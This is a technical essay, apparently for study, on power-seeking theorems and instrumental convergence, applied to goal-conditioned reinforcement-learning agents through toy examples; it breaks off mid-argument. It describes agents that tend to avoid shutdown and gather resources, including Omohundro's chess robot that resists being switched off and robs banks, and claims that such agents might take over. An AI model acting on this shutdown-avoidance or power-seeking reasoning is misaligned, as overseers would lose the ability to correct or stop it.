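# Power-seeking theorems applied to agents that take their goal as an input

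## Background: agents that are told their goal, and why power might be useful for most goals

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing, roughly, that for most goals the best policy (the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state) keeps many outcomes within reach, whereas a switched-off agent has only one outcome left. Researchers developed these theorems to formalize an older worry in AI safety that machines built for harmless purposes might still resist shutdown and gather resources, because staying on and having resources help with nearly any goal.

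A goal-conditioned agent is a trained system that accepts its goal as an input. Engineers train it once, and whoever uses it (the operator) then supplies a goal, such as a position for a robot arm to reach, a picture of the wanted result, or a sentence. This makes it an unusual and convenient test case for the theorems, because it can pursue many of the goals covered by "most goals" in turn with the same weights, whereas for most machines these are only goals the machine might have had.

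### A robot with four places to end up

The theorems and the training methods both use a model called the Markov decision process. In a small example, a delivery robot stands at its dock, where it can switch itself off or roll into a corridor. From the corridor, it can enter the lab, the store or the office. Switching off is permanent, and once the robot enters one of these three rooms, it stays there.

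The six states are the dock, the corridor, the three rooms and Off. The actions are rolling, entering a room and switching off. The model also includes the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example every move succeeds, though a real robot's wheel might slip. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier route.

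The reward function specifies the robot's goal by assigning a number to each state. Some authors assign the number to the move instead. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of all discounted rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Suppose the lab gives a reward of 1 per step, every other state gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot reaches the corridor at step 1 and the lab at step 2, so going to the lab returns 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1, while switching off returns 0. Now suppose Off gives 0.95 per step. The robot reaches Off at step 1, one step sooner than the lab, so switching off returns 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Switching off is now optimal, even though the lab gives more reward per step. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, going to the lab is optimal again, with a return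 of 98.01 against 94.05. The robot stays on when the states beyond the corridor offer a higher discounted return than Off, and it gets no reward for staying on in itself.

### One policy, many goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward, and ordinarily produces a policy for one reward function. This policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal g as input, and is written π(a | s, g). For a well-trained delivery robot, π(roll | dock, lab) is close to 1 and π(roll | dock, Off) is close to 0.

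The policy's goal space is the set of goals it can take, here the four places where the robot can come to rest. The goal distribution is how often each goal comes up, and it can differ between training and use. For example, an engineer may train the robot on all four goals equally often and then sell it to a customer who only asks for the lab.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code that stands for it, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. A goal can be as strict as an exact target image or as loose as an instruction to find a red or wooden object. A family of reward functions replaces the usual single one, while the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. In the standard version of the problem, engineers choose this family in advance.

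The code comes from the goal encoder, the learned part of the network that turns a goal into the internal numbers the policy acts on. The modern design goes back to *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). A value function estimates the return available from a state. The paper's version, V(s, g; θ), also takes a goal g as input, and θ is the network's weights. In one version, a subnetwork turns the state into a vector φ(s), the goal encoder turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two into an estimate. To train both subnetworks, Schaul and colleagues put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, factorised the table into short state and goal vectors, and fitted each subnetwork to the corresponding vectors. An agent that always takes the action with the best estimate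 then has a policy for every goal in the space.

An encoder is attractive because it may handle goals it wasn't trained on. In a small gridworld with deadly lava squares, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the possible goals and got usable behaviour on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained only on goals in three of the rooms, and the network could still reach goals in the fourth. The maze design helped, since the network represented goals with the same features as states. These toy worlds show that a goal space can extend past the goals used in training, but they don't guarantee that it will.

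In reinforcement training, the trainer begins each episode (one attempt) by drawing a starting state and a goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. At every step, the agent acts and receives the reward for that goal, commonly −1 while the goal is unmet and 0 once the agent has met it. An untrained agent hardly ever meets the goal, so nearly every attempt yields the same string of −1s and the agent has nothing to learn from.

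*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way around this problem called relabelling. After an episode, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time, replacing the original goal with one that the agent did reach. Suppose the operator says "lab" and the robot ends up in the store. The episode is worthless as an attempt to reach the lab, but the algorithm can train on it as a successful attempt to reach the store. The swap is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them.

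Andrychowicz and colleagues' simplest test was a row of bits that the agent flips one at a time to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and random flipping will not find the right one. A standard learner solved the task with up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it managed 50. They then used a simulated robot arm, where the goal was a target position for a box or puck. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of the three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing), but with it, the learner solved all three almost perfectly. It also learned faster when the training episodes had many different goals than when they all had the same one, so engineers have a reason to build a many-goal agent even when they care about a single goal.

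With relabelling, the policy learns from goals the agent happened to reach as well as those the trainer sampled, which matters for any count of goals. For example, a delivery robot that keeps switching itself off by accident early in training gets a lot of practice at the goal "Off", even if nobody ever asks for it.

Language agents are now goal-conditioned in a loose sense, because their goal can be an open-ended request. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes agents that a user gives an objective in ordinary words. A large language model draws up a plan, and the system carries it out, adjusting as feedback arrives. The older method of relabelling is still used too, and *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies it to a learner made of explicit rules.

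### Means that suit almost any end

The worry about shutdown and resources predates these training methods. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their utility functions (numerical statements of their goals) from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources.

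Omohundro's opening example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why it would seek resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both. It could do so by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

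Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis says that several instrumental values, which are things worth having as a means, would make an agent's final goal more likely to come about for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (protecting one's present goal against change), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Tarsney observes that many if not all of the usual candidates can be grouped under power. An agent must survive to have any power to pursue its goals, and resources and intelligence increase that power.

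Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. His argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. In the mazes of Schaul and colleagues, nothing counts after the agent reaches its goal state, so the agent has a reason to stay switched on only until then. Bostrom also allowed that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find the effort not worthwhile.

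### Useful, pursued, harmful

Bostrom's thesis moves from one claim to another in a single sentence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger one that arguments about catastrophe need. His labels are worth keeping:

- Goal Realization: some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
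- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The delivery robot example illustrates these gaps. The corridor leads to three of the robot's four resting places, which is Goal Realization on a very small scale. Whether the robot enters the corridor when an operator says "lab" depends on the trained policy, and a badly trained one may not. Even if the robot never switches itself off on the way to the lab, it has not stopped a person from switching it off or harmed anyone, and the example includes no actions that would do either.

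Thorstad thinks that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish than Goal Realization, mainly because agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a fair point about people, but it has less force for the robot arm that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained, whose reward depended only on the position of a box. The arm can be given many goals, but it has only one at a time. It therefore has no second value to restrain it, and is limited instead by how little it can do.

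Goal Realization is open to dispute where power is concerned. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what instrumental rationality favours if an agent's intrinsic desires are random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, but on Tarsney's reading he does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim about power, but he doubts how much it predicts, because without some knowledge of an agent's final goals we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power.

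All of these arguments rely on a population of goals, which can represent different things. For Tarsney, it represents the ignorance of an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goal. The observer treats that goal as a random draw, in which any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) state their results for "most reward functions" and remark that these results do not depend on anyone's uncertainty. They also cite the 2015 work on universal value functions as a sign that some states are valuable for many reward functions.

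The observer of a goal-conditioned agent can know its goal, because somebody picks each one. The environment stays the same while the goal changes. The delivery robot's operator chooses from four commands, while infinitely many reward functions are possible over the robot's six states. What does a theorem about "most goals" imply for a single agent that accepts many goals?

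## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems behind the phrase "most goals" count goals in groups, as a decision with three possible endings can show. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. For simplicity, the paper treats death, the cherry and the apple as the only ways the game can end. The smaller set A contains only death, and the larger set B contains the cherry and the apple.

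Suppose a goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the player always picks the outcome with the highest number. There are six ways to hand out the numbers 10, 5 and 0:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

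Death is best under two of the goals and survival under four. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in the first row makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple instead makes the apple best. The same swaps in the second row give two more survival goals, and all four are different. Each goal that makes death best is therefore matched with two that make survival best. The same argument works for any three unequal utilities.

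### Counting within orbits

The six rows make up an orbit, the set of all goals you can get by permuting one goal's values among the outcomes. An orbit is smaller if some values are equal, because swapping equal values changes nothing. For example, the orbit of 10, 0, 0 has three members. There are infinitely many utility functions over three outcomes, but each belongs to exactly one orbit, and no orbit here has more than six members.

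Let θ be a goal, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that a decision rule picks something in B when its goal is θ. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, B beats A for most goals, with factor n, if in every orbit at least n times as many goals have p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) as have p(B | θ) < p(A | θ). Ties count for neither side.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit. Counting this way avoids a difficulty with infinite sets, where "most" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure. It also rules out exceptions for whole families of goals. Even if a goal puts an enormous value on death, most of its permutations will still favour survival. But every member of an orbit gets one vote, even though, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

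Majority comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose an orbit has three goals, under which a rule gives option X the scores 1, 2 and 3, option Y the scores 3, 1 and 2, and option Z the scores 2, 3 and 1. Then X beats Y under two of the three goals, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. We therefore can't safely chain comparisons to conclude that one option scores highest under most goals.

### Retargetability and the counting proof

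Turner and Tadepalli's central idea is that the tendency towards B comes from how easily a change of goal can change the decision. A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every goal θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), the permuted goal φ·θ reverses the inequality. For a utility maximiser in Pac-Man, φ can swap death and the cherry, because whenever death is strictly best, the cherry is strictly best after the swap. No permutation works in the other direction, because it would have to send the four goals that favour survival to four different goals that favour death, and there are only two.

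One such permutation guarantees that at least as many goals in each orbit favour B as favour A. A stronger majority takes several permutations, and some protection against counting the same goal twice. A rule is retargetable with factor n if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every goal θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each permutation flips the choice, so φᵢ·θ favours B.
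2. Each permuted goal φᵢ·θ belongs to the set of allowed goals.
3. The permuted goals are distinct: if i and j differ, φᵢ·θ is never the same goal as φⱼ·θ′, where θ′ is any goal in the orbit that favours A.

The second condition matters when the set of allowed goals is small. If the only allowed goals in Pac-Man are the two that give death a utility of 10, both swaps produce goals outside the set, and death is the better outcome under both allowed goals.

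The need for distinct goals is less obvious, and Turner and Tadepalli construct a strange rule to show it. With utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, the rule picks death under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival under the other three orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns every death goal into a survival goal, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. But both swaps produce the same three survival goals, so there are as many survival goals as death goals, not twice as many.

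By Theorem 3.6, if a rule is retargetable from A to B with factor n, then B beats A for most goals with factor n. The proof is one line of counting. Let O_A be the goals in some orbit that favour A, let O_B be the goals that favour B, and let φᵢO_A be the goals we get by applying φᵢ to everything in O_A. Vertical bars give the size of a set. Then:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁O_A ∪ … ∪ φₙO_A| = |φ₁O_A| + … + |φₙO_A| = n|O_A|

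The inequality uses the first two conditions. Every permuted goal is allowed and favours B, so it lies in O_B, which must be at least as large as the set of all permuted goals. The first equals sign uses distinctness. No goal appears in two of the groups, so the size of their union is the sum of their sizes. The second equals sign holds because a permutation never turns two different goals into the same goal, so each group is as large as O_A.

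Suppose that in an orbit, a goals favour A, b goals favour B, and the rest are ties. The theorem gives b ≥ na, so B's share of the goals that aren't ties, b/(a + b), is at least n/(n + 1). With n = 2 that is two-thirds, exactly the four rows out of six in the Pac-Man table. With n = 500 it is about 99.8%.

Turner and Tadepalli's bound of n/(n + 1) for the whole orbit applies to goals under which B does at least as well as A, so ties count in B's favour. The share of goals that strictly favour B can be much lower. For example, the utilities 10, 10 and 0 have an orbit with three members. Survival is strictly better if death gets the 0, but if a fruit gets the 0, death ties with the other fruit. No goal strictly favours death, so the theorem holds comfortably, but only one goal in three strictly favours staying alive.

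### POWER, copies and shutdown

Turner and colleagues introduced the orbit argument in 2021, in work that dealt only with optimal policies in Markov decision processes. Thorstad calls their framework the Orbital Markov Model and observes that most other power-seeking theorems build on it. The framework combines a measure of power with a way to compare sets of options.

The measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, formalises the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

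POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V* is the highest expected return from s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front turns a discounted sum, which can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like a reward per step.

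To calculate POWER for the delivery robot, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Off the robot receives the same reward forever, so Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the corridor the robot can choose the best of three rooms, so the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average, so rolling seeks more POWER than switching off. Once the robot enters the lab, its POWER falls to 1/2. "Power-seeking" in this sense compares one choice with another, and an optimal agent may well give up options later to reach its goal.

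Whether the corridor or Off has more POWER depends on the reward distribution. If Off is certain to have a reward of 1 and every other state 0, then Off has a POWER of 1 and the corridor 0. The orbit of that distribution contains six distributions, each of which puts the 1 on a different state. The corridor has more POWER in the three where the 1 falls on a room, Off has more in the one where it falls on Off, and they tie at zero in the two where it falls on the dock or the corridor itself.

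To compare sets of options, Turner and colleagues represent each option as a vector that records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The option's return is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the state's reward. One set of options contains a copy of a smaller set if swapping some pairs of states turns every vector in the smaller set into a vector in the larger one. The lab, store and office together contain three copies of Off, because Off can be swapped with any of the three rooms.

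Turner and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 for their results about where an agent ends up, and use average reward per step over an endless run, so brief visits along the way don't affect the average. Theorem 6.13 shows that a larger set of long-run behaviours beats a smaller one for most goals, with factor 1, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and neither shares states with the remaining behaviours. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where an agent can stay for ever. If the agent could settle somewhere else, policies that maximise average reward tend not to settle in that state.

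This applies to Off, but equally to the lab or to one spot on the floor where a robot could stand idle. The robot can pass through that spot and leave again, but it can't leave Off, so if it doesn't end up in Off, it never entered that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that such policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether in the many environments that represent it as a state with no exit.

The robot example also shows how much the result depends on patience. If one state has a reward of 1, another has 0.95 and the other four have 0, there are 30 possible goals, which form one orbit. When only average reward counts, rolling is strictly better under 21 of these goals, switching off is strictly better under 7, and 2 are ties. The ratio of 21 to 7 is three to one, which matches the three rooms and one Off state. With a discount factor of 0.9, rolling is better under 20 goals and switching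 off under 10. Switching off is now also better in the three cases where Off has 0.95 and a room has 1, as it was in the earlier comparison with the lab. As the discount factor approaches 0, only the next state matters, and Off and the corridor are each better under the same number of goals.

Turner and colleagues have a theorem for every discount factor, which they use to suggest that a robot will tend not to smash a vase immediately, since doing so removes options. But its symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy. The robot already fails them, because the route to Off is one step shorter than the route to any room, and no relabelling of states can change that. Irregular randomness can put a case outside even Theorem 6.13, because the proof doesn't cover sets of options that are only almost similar. For example, it doesn't cover a robot with a slightly slippery wheel, though it would be surprising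 if that destroyed the robot's tendency. Tarsney complains that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces, and these requirements are good examples.

Corollary 6.14 is also narrower than some of the claims made around it in the 2021 paper. The paper says that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if that were physically possible. The corollary implies this only if the model includes a person who can reach the switch and a move that stops them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but the theorems don't prove this. Even within the 2021 paper, acting optimally doesn't always mean seeking POWER, because in some environments the route with more POWER is a detour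 for most goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results establish that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not that they pursue power. He adds that the results assume almost nothing about designers. Permuting a desirable reward function produces many undesirable ones, but he says we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. He is right about what the proofs contain. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect it may be hard to find permutations of a reward function that don't reward bad power-seeking. That suspicion needs separate evidence, because we can't turn a count of goals into a probability without specifying how likely each goal is.

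### Optimality goes, symmetry stays

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem that covers only optimal policies applies to few of them. Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 doesn't require optimality. It covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and each option's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The theorem still requires B to contain n copies of A, each produced by a swap that leaves the full menu of options unchanged and doesn't disturb the other copies. Given this symmetry, B beats A for most goals with factor n.

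The proof rests on the fact that such a rule is blind to labels. If we swap two outcomes and swap their utilities too, every expected utility is the same as before, so the probabilities are too. Let φᵢ be the swap that carries A onto the copy Bᵢ inside B, and suppose the rule favours A under the utility function u. Then:

p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u)

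The two ≥ signs hold because Bᵢ is part of B, the two equals signs follow from blindness to labels, and the > sign is the assumption that u favours A. The permuted goal therefore favours B, which is the first condition for retargetability. Different swaps also produce different goals, because after the swap φᵢ the copy Bᵢ is more likely than any other copy.

The argument does not require the rule to pursue its goal well. A rule that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility does as badly as possible on all six goals in the Pac-Man table, but it dies only in the two rows where death has utility 0 and survives in the other four. It therefore has the same two-to-one tendency to survive as a rule that always picks the outcome with the highest utility.

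A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T sets how random its choices are. At T = 1, its chance of surviving is about 0.7% in the two rows where death has utility 10, 99.3% where death has 5, and over 99.9% where death has 0. Again, four of the six rows favour survival. Raising the temperature makes the chooser follow its goal less closely, but never reduces the number of rows that favour survival. Above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely than death in every row, because there are two fruits and only one ghost. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for rules that settle for a good enough outcome (satisficing) or draw at random from the best few (quantilizing).

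They also showed that larger sets of options produce stronger tendencies, a question the 2021 paper had left open. If going right offers 500 copies of the options available by going left, then right beats left for at least 500 times as many reward functions as the reverse.

θ can determine the reward used in training instead of being a utility function given to a finished agent. Turner and Tadepalli use it this way in their analysis of learned policies in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where retargetability is a property of the training process and power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. They warn in a footnote that a capable trained policy may not be best understood as optimizing its reward function. A network that training has biased toward particular behaviours isn't blind to labels either, so Theorem A.13 doesn't automatically apply to it.

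### Rules that ignore their goal

A rule that always picks death isn't retargetable from A to B, since no permutation of its goal changes its choice. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, and shouldn't, because the rule picks death under all six goals.

A rule that picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3 survives with probability 2/3 whatever its goal. No goal makes death more likely than survival, so the rule satisfies the conditions trivially. So does a rule that always picks the cherry, which counts as retargetable from death to fruit although nobody can retarget it in the everyday sense. A delivery robot that drives to the lab whatever its operator says is also formally retargetable, from Off to the rooms. The theorem's conclusion is true of this robot, but its goals don't affect whether it stays on. If an agent avoids shutdown under most goals, we therefore can't tell whether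 the goals had any influence. To find out, we would need to see it switch off when that is the goal.

The definition also allows goals that don't refer to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and survival if it is any of the other five. Swapping 1 with each of those five numbers gives a factor of 5.

### Choosing moves and choosing endings

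A rule can be retargetable over its immediate actions or over the outcomes it eventually brings about, and the two can lead to opposite behavior under most goals. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it chooses the one that takes it down a ladder. If its goal assigns rewards directly to moves, and it takes the move with the highest reward, then it dies under most goals because four of the five moves are fatal. If its goal assigns rewards to the places it could end up, and most of these lie beyond the ladder, then it climbs down under most goals.

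The difference appears even for random rules. Pac-Man gets a fruit and survives two times out of three if he chooses among endings at random, but he survives only half the time if he chooses between left and right at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

At its dock, the delivery robot can either roll or switch off. If each command specifies the next move, one command makes it roll and one makes it switch off, so there is no tendency either way. If each command specifies a resting place instead, three commands require it to roll and one requires it to switch off. Turner and Tadepalli think retargetability over actions is less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice, since people mostly want machines that can bring about results several steps away.

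## Reading "most goals" as a count of commands

When an operator's commands name resting places, three of the delivery robot's four commands require it to stay on. This small count is already a case of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, with the command in the place of the parameter θ. To put it generally, let g be any goal in the goal space of a goal-conditioned policy, and define

f(B | g) = the probability that the policy, given goal g in a fixed starting state, ends in B

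with f(A | g) defined in the same way. The goal space is now the set of allowed goals. If the policy meets the three conditions for retargetability with factor n, Theorem 3.6 applies to its commands.

The substitution needs no new proof, because Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem for any function that gives A and B a number for each θ. They note that A and B needn't be events with probabilities. The theorem does need goals that we can permute. Commands that name places are easy to permute, since we can swap one place for another. It is less clear what it would mean to permute two English sentences.

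### One agent instead of many possible agents

In Turner and Tadepalli's account of learning, θ enters earlier, as a setting of the training process, so they call that process retargetable and only the resulting policy power-seeking. For each θ, the probability of B is an average over the policies that training might produce.

One of their examples from *Montezuma's Revenge* shows the difference. Suppose the starting state of the game gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we swap the rewards of the starting state and the end of the game, an algorithm that explores well enough will learn to finish the game instead. The two training runs produce two networks, neither of which has to accept a goal as input. With a goal-conditioned player, the operator can make the same swap by asking for the starting state in one episode and the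 end of the game in the next, while the weights stay the same.

"Most goals" therefore counts different things in different settings. In Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of learning, it counts agents that engineers might have trained. In Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), it counts the goals that a single agent might have learned, given how it behaved in training. For a goal-conditioned agent, it counts inputs to a policy that already exists.

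This changes how much weight two criticisms carry. Clark (2026) observes in *The Veto Variable* that the theorem's tendencies range over orbits of objectives and are "not facts about any fixed agent". That is correct when the objective is part of the training setup. But a goal-conditioned policy's behavior across an orbit is a fact about a fixed agent, and anyone with the weights can check it by running the policy on each goal.

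Thorstad makes a related complaint, which he calls the motivational inertness of involution (an involution is a permutation that only swaps pairs). Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of some other state, we get an agent that avoids shutdown. But the actual agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do from the swap. Thorstad thinks the argument must be that this agent was lucky to end up with values that favour shutdown, and that slightly different training could easily have produced one with other values. He finds that claim hard to assess.

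Nobody has to assess it when the goal is an input, because the swapped values are then another command that the operator may give tomorrow. Thorstad's complaint still applies to any single command, though. If the operator says "Off", a competent delivery robot switches off, even though three other commands would have kept it on. The count predicts what happens over many commands, but it is no use to someone who already knows the current command.

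### State-reaching goals form a single orbit

Many goal-conditioned agents take goals of the form "reach state s". As a reward function, such a goal gives 1 to state s and 0 to every other state. A permutation can only change which state gets the 1, so the orbit of "reach the lab" is the set of all goals of this form. Turner and colleagues give this set as an example of an orbit. Permuting only the delivery robot's four resting places gives 24 permutations but only four goals, because six permutations send the 1 to any given place.

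The other common convention, a reward of −1 while the goal is unmet and 0 afterwards, leads to the same result. It subtracts 1 from every state's reward, so a permutation still only moves the one exceptional state.

In general, the theorem covers infinitely many orbits, including orbits of reward functions that nobody would write down. It is much more concrete for an agent that accepts only state-reaching goals, because all of that agent's goals come from one orbit. In a small environment, an engineer can print this entire orbit as a list of commands. If the goal space leaves out some states, the count covers only the remaining goals.

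### Forty goals and a locked door

Suppose a robot starts in a room with 10 goal cells marked on the floor. A locked door leads to a second room with 30 more. The key hangs in a corner, so fetching it is a detour on the way to any of the first 10 cells. The operator names one of the 40 cells at the start, and the robot succeeds when it stands there, with or without the key. Suppose also that the policy is competent, meaning it takes a shortest route to every goal.

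Let A be the 10 cells in the first room and B the 30 cells behind the door. The policy ends in B exactly when the goal is in B, so f(B | g) is 1 for 30 goals and 0 for 10. To find the retargeting factor, number the first room's cells 1 to 10 and the others 11 to 40, and take three permutations:

- φ₁ swaps 1 with 11, 2 with 12, and so on up to 10 with 20.
- φ₂ swaps 1 with 21, 2 with 22, and so on up to 10 with 30.
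- φ₃ swaps 1 with 31, 2 with 32, and so on up to 10 with 40.

Goal 4, for example, becomes 14, 24 and 34. Each is behind the door, the robot accepts each as a command, and no other first-room goal becomes any of them. The three conditions for retargetability therefore hold with n = 3. They can't hold with n = 4, because that would require 40 different goals behind the door and there are only 30.

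By the theorem, at least three times as many goals lead the robot through the door as keep it in the first room, so at least 30 of the 40 lead it through. In this example, exactly 30 do. The door won't open without the key, so the robot also takes the key for those 30 goals.

The theorem concerns only where the robot ends up, so the conclusion about the key also depends on a fact about the door. We can treat survival in the same way. Suppose the robot can also switch itself off, and "Off" is a 41st command. Then one command requires the robot to switch off and the other 40 require it to stay on until it arrives, so the factor for survival is 40.

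The outcomes in this example are cells, although a full state of the environment would also record whether the robot is holding the key. Cells are a legitimate choice because Turner and Tadepalli allow many kinds of outcomes, including states, whole trajectories and the receipt of a physical item. But the choice affects the numbers. If the operator could also give commands such as "stand in cell 4 holding the key", 10 more commands would need the key, and the robot would take it for 40 of the 50 commands.

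All of these figures weight each command equally, but an operator who names only cells in the first room will never see the robot touch the key.

### From goal-conditioned values to POWER

The optimal version of a goal-conditioned value function, V*(s, g), is the optimal value of state s under the reward function for g. If we average it over a finite goal space G, we get

(1/|G|) × Σ V*(s, g)

where the sum runs over every goal g in G. This is the average optimal value from which Turner and colleagues calculate POWER, with the reward function drawn evenly from the agent's own goals. To get POWER itself, we subtract the reward for already being in s and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, as before.

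For a state-reaching goal g, suppose every move succeeds, the agent needs d steps to get from s to g, and it can stay there. Then V*(s, g) = γᵈ/(1 − γ), and after the subtraction and rescaling the goal contributes γᵈ⁻¹. A goal the agent can no longer reach contributes 0, and a goal it has already reached contributes 1. POWER is the average of these contributions. As the discount factor approaches 1, POWER approaches the share of commands the agent could still carry out.

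In the delivery robot's corridor, three of the four goals are one step away and the fourth, Off, is out of reach, so POWER is 3/4. At Off it is 1/4, because the only command the robot can still obey is the one for Off. At the dock, with a discount factor of 0.9, it is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.925. The dock has the most POWER because the robot can still reach all four goals from there.

In the locked room, with a discount factor γ close to 1, the robot's POWER at the start is close to 1, because it can fetch the key and reach all 40 cells. If the key fell down a drain, the robot's POWER would drop to about 1/4. But taking the key from the hook barely changes its POWER, because it could already take the key at any time. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most the range of possible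 rewards times (1 − γ). If the robot can take the key and hang it up again in one step each, the difference at γ = 0.99 is at most 0.01. So the robot takes the key for three-quarters of its goals, even though doing so hardly counts as seeking POWER.

A trained network supplies estimates for its own policy, which may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to this case by replacing the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows about. This makes pol nearly a goal-conditioned policy. In their example, turning left leads to two endings that are easy to find. Turning right leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An ideal agent has more POWER on the right, while an agent that hasn't found those two actions has more on the left. An average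 over the goals an agent has learned to reach therefore measures what that agent can do, which may differ from what the environment allows.

### Is the result only bookkeeping?

A sceptic could say that the locked-room calculation didn't need a theorem. We stipulated that 30 goals lie behind the door, that the door opens only with the key, and that the robot goes where the operator sends it, so the robot takes the key 30 times. On this view, all we learn from the theorem about goal-conditioned agents is that most goals lie where only a living, key-holding agent can go.

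Gallow similarly complains that, in the wider debate, some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful, which makes the claim both easy to establish and uninteresting. Tarsney quotes and answers this complaint.

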